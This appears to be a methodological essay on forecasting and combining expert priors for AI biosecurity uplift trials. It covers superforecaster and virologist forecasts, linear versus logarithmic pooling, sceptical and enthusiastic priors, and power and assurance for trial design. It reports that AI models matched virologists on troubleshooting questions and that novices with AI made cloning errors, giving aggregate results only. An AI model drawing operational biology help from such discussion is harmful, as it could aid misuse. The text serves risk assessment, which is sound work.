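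The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year. It rose to 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting experiments. The superforecasters gave similar answers. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% in another scenario, where AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. That fell to 0.4% if developers protected their models against misuse and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

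The institute also asked when AI would reach each level. Most experts expected the capabilities to arrive between 2030 and 2040. According to the abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median respondent thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. The survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, according to a TIME article that Wish Pittsburgh republished. By April 2025, at least five years earlier than the median forecast, the institute and SecureBio had found that OpenAI's o3 model matched the top virologists.

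The earlier panel's failure was in one respect bigger than that of the virologists in the Active Site survey. The panel only had to predict how well AI would score on a test, whereas the virologists had to predict how untrained people would behave in an unusual experiment.

### Too late on skill, too soon on help

People from the same groups thus expected AI to become skilled later than it did, but to help novices sooner than it did. These errors are compatible because the virology test measures how well a model answers questions written by experts, while a laboratory trial measures what novices get done. The novices must also know what to ask, notice when an answer is wrong, and do the work by hand. Forecasters can underestimate a model's skill and still overestimate how much it helps novices if they assume that novices can put most of that skill to use.

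Novices with AI score well below the models alone even on test questions, before any lab work is involved. According to METR, o3 outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gives average scores on the same test of 22% for leading experts, 28% for novices with AI, and 55% to 61% for the latest models working alone. The novice figure comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. Some of the gap between the novices and the latest models may reflect differences between the models, but a novice who had copied a current model's answers would have scored about twice as high.

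Rodriguez and colleagues used the notebooks of the Active Site participants who had used AI to reconstruct what they did in the cloning task. Sixty of the 77 requested materials. The trial's analysis had counted 56 of those 60 as choosing correctly because their lists included the right DNA fragments. But in their last attempt, 27 of the 60 used the wrong fragments and another four used the wrong assembly method. Of the remaining 29, who could still have succeeded, 12 did.

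The forecasters' mistake does not clearly show that they were wrong to expect good advice to help novices, because many novices never got good advice. Among those who had a workable plan, 41% succeeded. Rodriguez and colleagues caution that those without one might have failed at the bench for other reasons, so 41% is an upper estimate.

Using AI seems to correct the expectation that it will help. Hong and colleagues asked participants in weeks 2 and 8 how useful they thought LLMs were. Over that time, belief that LLMs would have helped grew significantly in the control arm, while belief that LLMs had helped declined in the AI arm. The participants without AI moved closer to the forecasters' error, even though they were doing the same tasks in the same trial.

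The timing of the surveys may also have contributed. By August 2025, the news that o3 had matched top virologists was several months old, and forecasters who had learnt that they underestimated the pace of AI progress may have overcompensated. To test this guess, the institute would need the same people's answers to both surveys.

### How far people revised

Three months after the first Active Site survey, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again, now knowing the result and one another's forecasts. Most lowered their expectations of AI. Their median forecast for the AI arm in a repeat of the trial was 7% for 2026 and 11% for 2030.

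The middle half of the forecasts for 2026 ran only from 6% to 7.5%, which is closer agreement than the evidence justifies. Even for the 2025 models, the trial's data with a flat prior put the AI arm's true rate between 2.1% and 12.6%, and the rate for newer models is more uncertain. Each respondent may have given a wide range around her own median, but an analyst who set the width of a prior from the spread of the medians would make it far too narrow. Respondents saw the result and each other's forecasts at the same time, so nobody can tell how much of the agreement came from the data and how much from following the group.

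The revised figure may also be too low. If all 60 people who requested materials had received correct advice and succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 of the 77 would have completed cloning, twice the actual number. In 2025, a third of those who completed cloning also finished the other two core tasks. If that share held, about 11% would finish the sequence, which is what respondents expected for 2030. This calculation is optimistic because the people who chose badly may also have been clumsier, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. Their analysis appeared in November 2026, after the second survey.

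Respondents changed their estimates of outbreak risk much less. They estimated the probability that humans would cause an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, with 26 people lowering their estimates, 30 keeping them the same and nine raising them. Among the 15 who had predicted the trial best, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. In the first survey, a quarter of respondents had put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference that a trial of laboratory skill could hardly resolve.

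The institute also asked how hypothetical results would change the respondents' estimates. If a repeat found that 25% of the AI arm and 5% of the control arm succeeded, their median estimate of the risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. A fivefold uplift in the laboratory would thus roughly double the estimate. If half of the participants succeeded, the median would be 1.3%.

Such "suppose" answers may be unreliable. In the July 2025 study, the median expert said that the yearly risk would be 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists. AI did match them, but when the institute surveyed forecasters on the Active Site trial later that year, their median risk was 0.3% again, even though the new definition of an outbreak was slightly broader. The two panels had different members, and some of the second may not have known about o3 or may have doubted that the test mattered. Still, the comparison suggests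 that what experts say they would believe if something happened can differ a good deal from what experts believe after it happens. Organisers who build a prior on conditional answers should survey the panel again when the condition comes true.

### The record on other questions

One trial is weak evidence for ranking superforecasters against domain experts, so it helps to look at larger sets of forecasts. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made predictions about AI, pandemics, nuclear weapons and climate change. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers are now known.

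Superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

This overall tie hides a pattern. On the AI questions, experts gave the actual outcomes two to four times as much probability as superforecasters did:

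| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score that AI reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score that AI reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score that AI reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI performs at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

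The superforecasters were closer on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Plants that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 320,000 tonnes from superforecasters and 600,000 from experts.

In all of these cases the superforecasters expected less change than the experts did, and they were more accurate only where change was slow. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that they also tended to give lower figures for biological risk than the specialists did. Their success on the Active Site trial fits this pattern, because few novices succeeded and low forecasts did well. We don't yet know whether the superforecasters understood novices better or were simply cautious in a case where low forecasts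 turned out to be right. A trial in which a newer model helped a great deal would separate the two explanations, and the superforecasters might well be the least accurate group in it.

Cautious forecasts have a good record, though. Individual participants in the tournament did not beat either of two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. The equivalent rule for an uplift trial is that AI makes no difference. In the Active Site trial, that rule would have predicted the control arm's rate of 8% for the AI arm, which would have beaten every group's median forecast. Analysts should score any panel against this rule as well as against other panels.

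Taking the median of many participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, over five times the gap between the groups, so the number of people asked mattered much more than their profession. Even so, the combined forecasts beat the no-change rule only weakly and did not beat trend extrapolation. Accuracy on these short-term questions was unrelated to participants' views on long-term risk, so a superforecaster's success in predicting a laboratory trial is not a reason to put more trust in their estimate of the probability of a pandemic.

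The tournament's questions were mostly about events and trends. The largest body of evidence on forecasts of experiments comes from social science. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analyses all 100 projects that researchers posted on the Social Science Prediction Platform, a public forecasting site, from 2020 to 2024. More than 4,700 forecasters made 53,298 forecasts on the site. Results were available for 66 of the projects, on subjects ranging from cash grants to voter turnout.

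Forecasters overestimated treatment effects on average, as they did for AI in the laboratory, but their average forecast still predicted quite well which treatments would have larger effects. Academics were slightly more accurate than others, but expertise in the relevant field did not help. A panel of motivated people who forecast repeatedly did better than the rest.

People who were more confident in their forecasts were less accurate. A summary of the paper that DellaVigna (2025) shared online attributes this to a subset of persistently overconfident forecasters. This is a problem for elicited priors because the usual arithmetic gives the most weight to the experts who are surest of their answers, and these data suggest trusting them least.

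DellaVigna and Vivalt recommend shrinking the forecasts towards smaller effects and giving more weight to people with a good record. Adjusting in the same direction probably makes sense for AI uplift, but the size of the adjustments may not carry over, because AI models change more from year to year than cash grants do. With only one large laboratory trial to learn from, any precise correction factor for uplift forecasts would be a guess.

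### Whom to ask

Different groups did better on different parts of a prior. The Active Site data are now the best source for the control arm, and a panel should see them before it answers. This removes most of the virologists' disadvantage. Applying their ratio of 1.33 to the observed control rate of 6.6% gives a forecast of 8.8% for the AI arm, which is closer to the actual 5.2% than the 13% from the superforecasters' ratio. It would therefore be a mistake to drop virologists from the next panel because of their 30% forecast, though this comparison also rests on one trial and a ratio of medians.

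Virologists are most likely to know where a beginner will fail and which advice would prevent it. Superforecasters have more practice at turning such knowledge into numerical ranges. A sensible approach is to have virologists write out the obstacles at each step, give that account to both groups, and ask each group to estimate the rates. No experiment has tested this approach on an uplift question.

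The change in the Active Site participants' opinions is another reason to include people who have watched novices use chatbots. Watching novices may correct a bias that laboratory and forecasting skill do not remove.

Neither virologists nor superforecasters have earned much trust in predicting what AI models will be able to do. The organisers can instead measure today's models, extend the recent trend, and ask the panel only how much models with that level of skill would help a novice.

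AI systems could also provide forecasts, and their record is improving quickly. In September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest, for the first time, and an analysis by the institute that July suggested that AI systems had matched superforecasters, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. But much of an uplift prior consists of answers to conditional ("suppose") questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, reports that when the institute tested AI systems on such questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts it quotes still thought AI systems were worse than top superforecasters on conditional questions. An AI forecast is easy to add and can be reported alongside the human ones until a trial shows which was closer.

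Whoever is on the panel, organisers should keep each forecaster's individual answers and score them when the trial's results are published. The institute has already collected forecasts for repeats of the Active Site trial in 2026 and 2030. If someone runs those repeats, the people who answered will have a record on AI uplift over more than one trial, which almost no virologist or superforecaster has now.

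## Whether to combine differing priors or keep them separate

An analyst working on a repeat of Active Site's trial could start from very different priors. For the original trial, the median superforecaster expected 16% of novices to succeed with AI, and the median virologist expected 40%. The analyst can combine these priors into one or run the analysis separately with each. The better choice depends on why the experts disagree.

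### Why experts disagree

Some priors differ because the experts interpreted the question differently. The question about ransoms in SaferAI's second study, for example, could be read in two ways, with baselines of $550,000 and $165,000. The mean, $357,500, is not the baseline under either reading. Discussion removes most disagreements of this kind, and Hanea and colleagues point out that it can reveal a misreading early enough for the organisers to reword the question. If the panel has already ended, the analyst should ask the experts how they interpreted the question before combining their priors.

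Experts may also disagree because they have seen different evidence. An AI evaluator may have seen a 2026 model choose the right DNA fragments, while an instructor has watched a class of beginners contaminate their cells. Sharing the evidence usually brings their estimates closer, but some of the gap may remain. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has questioned many climate scientists, describes a way to find out why. He brings a junior colleague who has just reviewed the literature and who mentions any published result that conflicts with an expert's answer. Sometimes the expert had forgotten the study and changes the answer. More often the expert knows the study but doubts the instrument's calibration.

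An expert who distrusts a study won't change her mind just because it appears in the dossier. She has a different model of the world, or at least a different view of which evidence counts. SaferAI's two groups of cybersecurity experts disagreed in this way about what a benchmark score implies for real attacks. Discussion can show what experts disagree about and which experiment would settle the question, but it seldom brings them to agreement.

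The gap between superforecasters and virologists could have any of these causes. Without the respondents' written reasons, nobody can tell how much an hour of conversation would have narrowed it.

### Three formulas

Linear pooling, the formula in Cooke's classical model, takes a weighted average of the experts' curves. Logarithmic pooling multiplies the curves together, after raising each to the power of its weight:

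f(x) ∝ f₁(x)^w₁ × f₂(x)^w₂

The weights sum to one, and the analyst rescales the result so that the total probability is also one. *Choosing the weights for the logarithmic pooling of probability distributions* (de Carvalho, Villela and colleagues, 2015) shows that combining Beta priors this way gives another Beta distribution, whose parameters are the weighted averages of the experts' parameters, so the analyst can calculate it without a computer. The third method, averaging quantiles, is simpler still. The analyst averages the experts' 5th percentiles, then their medians, then their 95th percentiles.

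Suppose expert A's prior for the AI arm is Beta(4, 36), with a mean of 10%, and expert B's is Beta(20, 20), with a mean of 50%. Each has a prior weight of 40. With equal weights on the two experts, the three formulas give these results:

| | Mean | Chance of a rate below 20% | 20% to 40% | Above 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 10% | 97% | 3% | under 1% |
| Expert B | 50% | under 1% | 10% | 90% |
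| Linear pool | 30% | 48% | 7% | 45% |
| Logarithmic pool, Beta(12, 28) | 30% | 7% | 84% | 9% |
| Averaged quantiles | 30% | 4% | 90% | 6% |

The linear pool keeps both peaks and the gap between them. The other two formulas put most of the probability in that gap, although A and B assigned it only 3% and 10%. A reader who saw only the logarithmic pool would think the panel was fairly sure the rate was near 30%.

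Reporting only the centre of the linear pool can also mislead. The pool's mean is also 30%, and its median is 28%. TU Delft's *More on averaging quantiles*, from a course on expert judgement, gives an invented example in which one expert puts the chance of a dike failing at 5% and another at 85%. With equal weights, the linear pool has a median of 46%, from which a reader learns almost nothing about the dike. Anyone who uses a linear pool for rival views should therefore show the whole curve.

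Logarithmic pooling also gives more weight to more confident experts. If B were less certain, with a prior of Beta(5, 5), the logarithmic pool would be Beta(4.5, 20.5), with a mean of 18%, while the linear pool's mean would stay at 30%. This is an advantage if confidence reflects knowledge, but many experts give ranges that are too narrow. Williams and colleagues add that if one expert gives a value zero probability, so does the logarithmic pool, whatever the others think. Beta priors avoid this because they give every rate some probability, but the PERT curves in SaferAI's second study give zero probability to any value outside their limits.

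### Consistency and accuracy

*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes two consistency tests that a pooling formula might be expected to pass. One is that pooling the priors and then updating on the trial's data should give the same answer as updating each prior first and then pooling. Logarithmic pooling passes this test, but linear pooling with fixed weights fails it.

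The other test is whether merging outcomes before pooling gives the same probabilities as merging them afterward. Linear pooling passes and logarithmic pooling fails. Suppose two experts both give a 50% chance that AI helps novices. One gives a 48% chance that it hinders them and a 2% chance that it makes no difference, and the other gives the reverse. A logarithmic pool of the three outcomes raises the chance that AI helps to 72%. If the analyst first merges "hinders" and "no difference" into one outcome, the pool gives 50%.

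No formula can pass both tests. Some statisticians defend the formulas by arguing that a pooled distribution isn't any one person's belief, so it needn't obey the rules for an individual's beliefs. But they thereby concede O'Hagan's complaint that the pooled distribution represents nobody's beliefs.

Performance on real questions matters more to an analyst than either test. In *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, Cooke (2022) compared averaged quantiles with linear pools in 49 studies covering 580 questions with known answers. At the 5% level, he rejected the hypothesis of good calibration in 28 studies for averaged quantiles but in only two for equally weighted linear pools. Averaged medians also had a larger relative error as central estimates, with a geometric mean of 0.63 compared with 0.43 for the linear pools.

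Calibration is poor because averaging quantiles discards the experts' disagreement. The width of the 90% range is the average width of the experts' ranges, however far apart those ranges lie. The variance of an equally weighted linear pool is the average of the experts' variances plus the variance of their means, so it grows as the means move apart. For A and B, the standard deviation is 21 percentage points with linear pooling and 6 with averaged quantiles.

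Cooke has long advocated linear pooling with performance weights, but others have reached a different conclusion. *Is it better to average probabilities or quantiles?* tests both methods on professional forecasts of economic growth and inflation, and argues that averaging quantiles can do better even when the linear pool is overconfident. Yu, Taylor and Meng, in *Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining*, also note that linear pools can be too wide. The results may differ because professional economists use much the same data and seldom disagree as much as A and B do. Uplift experts do disagree that much, so Cooke's evidence is probably the better guide for them.

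He does see one good use for averaging quantiles, which is interpolating between two distributions from the same expert. If a virologist has given distributions for the AI arm at control rates of 5% and 9%, the analyst can average their quantiles to get her distribution at 7%. A linear pool of the two would be needlessly wide.

Logarithmic pooling also has defenders. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) explains that it amounts to averaging the experts' evidence, and cites two studies in which it did very well on real forecasts. If one forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.1% and another gives it 50%, the logarithmic pool is about 3%, whereas the plain average is 25%. The lower figure is sensible if the forecaster who gave 0.1% is confident because they know more, but nobody has yet shown that the most confident respondents in the uplift surveys did.

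### The case for a single prior

A government has to choose one policy, and researchers have to choose one design for a trial, so someone must eventually combine the experts' views. Hanea and colleagues find that users of elicitation usually need a single estimate. If the analyst supplies several priors without weights, the official who reads them will weight them privately, perhaps by choosing the one that suits her. If the analyst instead publishes a formula for combining the priors, others can at least object to the weights.

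Spiegelhalter, Freedman and Parmar (1994), in *Bayesian Approaches to Randomized Trials*, describe a decision that needed one prior. Nine clinicians estimated how much a new radiotherapy schedule called CHART would improve two-year disease-free survival in head and neck cancer. Two of them gave ranges that did not overlap. The statisticians took a plain average of the nine distributions, which had a median improvement of 11 percentage points and an 8% chance that the new schedule was worse.

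The clinicians had also said they would want an improvement of about 10 to 13 points before changing their practice. The pooled prior gave a 45% chance of less than that and a 40% chance of more. Since the group was so evenly divided, the organisers could ethically assign patients at random. They could not have judged this for the group from nine separate priors.

Combining forecasts also tends to cancel errors when people err in different directions. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, taking a median across participants improved accuracy far more than choosing between superforecasters and experts did. But the group medians for the Active Site AI arm were all too high, so averaging them couldn't cancel the error. The average of the superforecasters' 16% and the virologists' 40% is 28%, which is closer than the virologists' median but still 23 points above the actual 5.2%. The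 superforecasters alone were 11 points too high.

### The case for separate priors

Morgan thinks it is generally better to show the range of judgements than to combine them. He argues that if experts hold different models of the underlying science, the combined distribution may not represent anyone's judgement. His colleague David Keith discussed the same problem for climate science in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?* (1996).

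An average of priors based on rival theories is hard to interpret because the theories are incompatible. If most novices will follow detailed advice from a chatbot, expert B may be right; if they won't, expert A may be. Weighting the two experts equally would make sense if their theories were equally likely to be true. But equal weights usually come from counting the experts who accepted an invitation, and a theory's popularity among them is weak evidence of how novices will behave.

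Morgan gives a firmer rule: analysts should never combine experts' distributions that will feed into a non-linear model. Suppose an agency wants the probability that at least one of ten people working separately will succeed. That probability is 65% at A's rate of 10% and 99.9% at B's rate of 50%. The average of the two results is 82%, but an analyst who averages the rates to 30% before doing the calculation gets 97%.

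But the rule is too strict for linear pools. If the analyst draws every input from one randomly chosen expert's curves, as SaferAI did, the average result for A and B is about 80%, slightly below 82% because the curves also allow for each expert's uncertainty about the rate. Such a simulation becomes misleading only when the analyst reduces the priors to a single average, pools each input separately, or reports one number instead of the two clusters of results.

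Separate priors are most useful when they lead to the same decision. Spiegelhalter and colleagues describe a trial of neutron therapy for pelvic cancer that had two different priors. One was the average of the opinions of ten clinicians and physicists, and it implied a 26% chance that neutron therapy was enough of an improvement to adopt. The other came from earlier trials with different doses, which had strongly favoured conventional radiotherapy. After 59 deaths in the new trial, the chance of a worthwhile benefit was only 0.4% even with the more favourable prior. The monitoring committee confirmed the decision to stop recruiting patients without needing to choose between the priors.

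Sometimes experts disagree so much that the organisers abandon their priors. Vail, Hornbuckle and colleagues (2001) decided not to use elicited priors to monitor their large trial because opinions beforehand varied so widely, as they report in *Prospective application of Bayesian monitoring and analysis*.

### Sceptical and enthusiastic priors

Clinical statisticians also have a standard way to represent extreme but reasonable views without asking anyone. A sceptical prior is centred on no effect and gives only a small chance, such as 5%, to an effect at least as large as the one the trial was designed to detect. An enthusiastic prior is equally wide but centred on that effect, with the same small chance that the treatment has no benefit or does harm.

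Spiegelhalter and colleagues recommend checking a result against whichever prior makes it harder to accept. If the data suggest an effect, the analyst should see whether someone with the sceptical prior would now believe in it, and if the data suggest little or no effect, she should check that result against the enthusiastic prior. According to *Bayesian methods in HTA*, a review of methods for assessing health technology, the purpose is to find out whether results should convince a wide range of reasonable people.

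The Active Site trial found no clear effect, so the enthusiastic prior is the relevant test. The next table uses a doubling of the success rate as the effect of interest and a normal distribution for the logarithm of the ratio, which is only a rough approximation with nine successes.

| | Sceptical: before | After | Enthusiastic: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median ratio of success rates | 1.0 | 0.93 | 2.0 | 1.52 |
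| Chance that AI helps at all | 50% | 42% | 95% | 88% |
| Chance that AI at least doubles success | 5% | 2% | 50% | 22% |

An enthusiast could therefore accept all the trial's core-task results and still expect AI to raise success by half. This position is realistic because the superforecasters' medians also imply a ratio of 2.0. The trial should have made enthusiasts doubt that AI doubles success, but it gives them little reason to stop believing that AI helps.

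The standard method for setting these priors assumes a larger trial than this one. When a trial has 90% power to detect the chosen effect, a sceptical prior carries about a quarter as much information as the planned data. Here each prior carries about 2.4 times as much information as the trial, so two people who started from these priors would still disagree after seeing the results. The analyst should report that disagreement instead of hiding it by averaging.

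Unlike formula-based priors, elicited priors can show which extreme is more plausible and why, if the organisers have recorded the experts' reasons. The two kinds work well together because the sceptical and enthusiastic priors show how widely reasonable opinion might range, while the experts' priors show what informed people believe.

### Letting the data change the weights

An analyst who can't choose between combining and separating can do some of both. She treats the linear pool as a mixture, a prior under which one of the experts' distributions is right but nobody knows which. Bayes' rule then updates the weights as well as the curves:

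new weight ∝ old weight × probability of the data under that expert's prior

For a Beta prior and a trial with *s* successes and *f* failures, the last term is proportional to B(a + s, b + f) / B(a, b). B is the beta function, the number a Beta curve is divided by to make its total probability one. An expert gains weight if her prior made the observed results likely. Cooke's method similarly weights experts using seed questions, but a mixture uses the trial itself.

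Reweighting also fixes a problem with linear pooling, which can give different answers depending on whether the analyst pools the experts' priors before or after updating them. If she updates each prior separately and then pools the results with the old weights, she ignores what the trial showed about the experts. If she uses the new weights instead, she gets the same answer as if she had pooled first.

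A small dataset hardly changes the weights unless the priors are far apart. In an example from De Carvalho and colleagues, four experts estimate how often a piece of equipment survives, and it then survives nine of ten tests. The probabilities of that result under the four priors are 0.237, 0.211, 0.256 and 0.163. If each expert started with a weight of 25%, the weights would become 27%, 24%, 30% and 19%.

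### Superforecasters and virologists

The forecasts of the Active Site trial show how much these choices matter. The calculations below treat the group medians from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey as the means of Beta priors. The medians don't determine how much weight each prior should get, so the prior weights of 10 and 40 per arm are assumptions.

With a weight of 10, the superforecasters' priors are Beta(0.8, 9.2) for the control arm and Beta(1.6, 8.4) for the AI arm. The virologists' are Beta(3, 7) and Beta(4, 6). Adding the results that Hong and colleagues report (five successes among 76 people without AI and four among 77 with it) gives these posterior means:

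| Prior | Assumed weight | Control arm | AI arm | Ratio of the means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 10 | 6.7% | 6.4% | 0.95 |
| Virologists | 10 | 9.3% | 9.2% | 0.99 |
| Superforecasters | 40 | 7.1% | 8.9% | 1.26 |
| Virologists | 40 | 14.7% | 17.1% | 1.17 |

The assumed weight affects the ratio more than the choice of group does. Raising the weight from 10 to 40 moves the superforecasters' ratio from slight harm to a 26% gain, while the groups never differ by more than 0.09 at the same weight. A team should therefore make sure that each group's range is believable before arguing over whose prior to use.

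The groups still disagree about the success rates themselves. At a weight of 40, the virologists' prior gives an estimate that 17% of novices succeed with AI, almost twice the superforecasters' figure. An official who cares about the number of capable people as well as the ratio would want to see both estimates.

The analyst could also use an equal mixture that keeps each group's two priors together as a pair. At a weight of 10, the control arm's results favour the superforecasters' prior by 5 to 1 and the AI arm's results favour it by 32 to 1. The combined odds are about 158 to 1, so the virologists' share of the mixture drops from 50% to 0.6%. At a weight of 40, the odds are about 1.6 million to 1, because a confident but wrong prior gives the observed data a probability near zero.

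Most of the 158 to 1 comes from the virologists overrating novices in general, so the trial did not refute their view of AI. If each group had applied its own ratio to the observed control rate, the means of their priors for the AI arm would have been 13.2% for the superforecasters and 8.8% for the virologists. At a weight of 10, the AI arm's results would then favour the virologists by 1.1 to 1, which is no real evidence for either group. A team that wants to know who was right about uplift should give both groups the same baseline before comparing them.

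The calculation also treats each group as one person. Some virologists must have forecast less than the median of 40%, and a mixture of all 17 individual priors would have shifted weight towards them instead of away from the whole group. Parry and colleagues have the individual forecasts and could calculate this mixture.

### The same calculation with 12 people per arm

Many uplift trials are much smaller than Active Site's. If 12 people in each arm had attempted the same tasks, one success per arm would have been a typical result. The posterior means would then be:

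| Prior | Assumed weight | Control arm | AI arm | Ratio of the means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 10 | 8.2% | 11.8% | 1.44 |
| Virologists | 10 | 18.2% | 22.7% | 1.25 |
| Superforecasters | 40 | 8.1% | 14.2% | 1.76 |
| Virologists | 40 | 25.0% | 32.7% | 1.31 |

The two arms did equally well in this imaginary trial, so the uplift in every row comes entirely from the priors. The gap between the groups is also wider than before, at 0.19 for a weight of 10 and 0.45 for a weight of 40, so the choice of group does matter here.

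A trial this small also provides only weak evidence for one group's prior over the other's. At a weight of 10, the odds favour the superforecasters' prior by only 8 to 1, so the virologists' prior still makes up 11% of a mixture that started out equal. The mixture's posterior means are 9.3% and 13.0%, a ratio of 1.40. Updating each group's prior separately and then averaging the results with the original equal weights would have given 13.2% and 17.3%.

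The worst case is a trial in which nobody succeeds, which would happen in about 23% of trials with 12 people per arm at Active Site's observed rates. With arms of equal size and equal prior weights, the ratio of the posterior means would then equal the ratio each group believed beforehand, 2.0 for the superforecasters and 1.33 for the virologists. A report that gave only a pooled figure would present the groups' prior beliefs as a trial result.

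### Counting people or counting groups

The survey had 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. If every person counts equally, the virologists get 22% of the weight, but if every group counts equally, they get a third. With only superforecasters and virologists, weighting by person gives the virologists 36% of the weight and the linear pool a mean of 24.7% for the AI arm, while weighting by group raises these to 50% and 28%.

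Weighting groups by headcount gives more weight to whichever group was easiest to recruit. This would be reasonable if each extra person brought new information, but members of a group often share training and read the same papers. If the errors of any two members have a correlation of 0.5, the average of 30 members' forecasts is as accurate as the average of about 1.9 independent forecasts, and the figure for 17 members is also about 1.9. The 13 additional superforecasters would add almost no accuracy, so they are a poor reason to give that group nearly twice the weight.

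Groups also share sources with each other. Superforecasters read what virologists write, and both see the same benchmark scores. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that when logarithmic pooling doesn't require the weights to sum to one, each expert should get a full weight of one if the experts' evidence is independent given the outcome. Evidence usually overlaps a good deal, so the weights should be much smaller. For two Beta priors that each have a weight of 10, full pooling weights would give a combined prior with a weight of about 20, as if the two groups had watched different novices. Pooling weights of one half would keep it at 10. The lower figure is safer when an analyst can't measure the overlap, and certainly for the institute's follow-up survey, in which everyone had seen the same trial result and one another's forecasts.

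It may be better to group experts by theory than by profession, because people in one profession can hold rival theories. Ha-Duong (2008), in *Hierarchical Fusion of Expert Opinion in the TBM*, sorted 16 climate experts into schools of thought. He used one rule to combine beliefs within a school and a more permissive one across schools, so that a large school couldn't outvote a small one. An uplift team could group its respondents in a similar way by asking each of them what mainly stops novices, such as bad advice, failure to follow good advice or clumsy technique. It could then pool the priors of people who give the same answer and run the trial's analysis once with each pooled prior.

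For Active Site's data, giving each person equal starting weight, instead of each group, would only have changed the odds in the superforecasters' favour from 158:1 to about 279:1. With 12 people per arm and one success in each, the odds would go from 8:1 to 14:1, cutting the virologists' share of the mixture from 11% to 7%. The team should choose the groups and their starting weights before the results arrive, because anyone who has seen the results can pick weights that give the answer they want.

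## Planning a trial with the prior, and checking the prior against the results

Before the results arrive, a team also has to decide how many people to recruit, and the prior can help with that too. Most teams base the decision on power, the probability that a trial will give a statistically significant result if the true success rates are exactly what the team assumed. For *n* people in each arm and a one-sided test at the 5% level, power is approximately

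Φ[(p₁ − p₀)/SE − 1.645], where SE = √{[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)]/n}.

Here p₁ is the success rate with AI, p₀ is the rate without it, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

### Power and assurance

The Active Site team assumed that 40.4% of novices would complete the core tasks with AI and 18.8% without it. With 75 people per arm, the standard error (SE) of the gap is 7.2 percentage points. The assumed gap is three times as large, so power is about 90%. Hong and colleagues aimed for 160 participants to allow for dropouts. The next table applies the same formula to the forecasts that Parry and colleagues collected.

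| Source of the assumed rates | Without AI | With AI | Power with 75 per arm | People per arm for 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active Site's plan | 18.8% | 40.4% | 90% | 75 |
| Median of all 77 respondents | 12% | 27% | 76% | about 115 |
| Superforecasters' medians | 8% | 16% | 45% | about 280 |
| Virologists' medians | 30% | 40% | 36% | about 385 |

The virologists expected a slightly larger gap than the superforecasters (10 points versus 8), but their medians give the trial lower power because success counts vary more by chance when rates are closer to 50%. If either group was right, the trial would more likely than not miss the effect. The team could not have used these forecasts to choose the trial's size, because it first contacted the forecasters in August 2025, when the sessions were nearly over.

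A power calculation assumes a single pair of rates, and nobody is sure what those rates are. Assurance is power averaged over the whole prior, so it gives the probability of a significant result while accounting for uncertainty about the rates. A computer can estimate it by simulating many thousands of trials, each with a pair of rates drawn from the prior, and running the planned test on each. The share of significant results is the estimate.

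Suppose a team plans to repeat the trial with 75 people per arm and uses the invented Sheffield panel's prior. At a control rate of 7%, that panel gave Beta(2.5, 12) for the AI arm. The calculation needs two more assumptions:

- The control rate is 4%, 7% or 12%, with probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%. This roughly matches what Active Site's control arm implies with a flat prior.
- The factor by which AI multiplies success has the same distribution at each control rate. This is a simplification, since an expert may expect a smaller factor when more people succeed unaided.

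The assurance is then 40%, 52% or 62%, depending on the control rate. The weighted average is 51%, so the trial would have about an even chance of a significant result.

Recruiting more people helps less than a power calculation suggests. With the control rate fixed at 7%, the figures are:

| People per arm | Power if the AI arm's rate is 16%, the panel's median | Assurance |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 54% | 52% |
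| 150 | 79% | 62% |
| 300 | 97% | 71% |
| No limit | 100% | 87% |

Assurance levels off at 87% as the trial grows because the panel gave a 13% chance that AI lowers the success rate, and no trial should find uplift in that case. A team that required 90% assurance under this panel's prior could never run a trial. It would do better to look at how much assurance each increase in sample size adds, and to calculate a second assurance for the opposite finding, such as ruling out a doubling of the success rate, because officials need to know about that result too.

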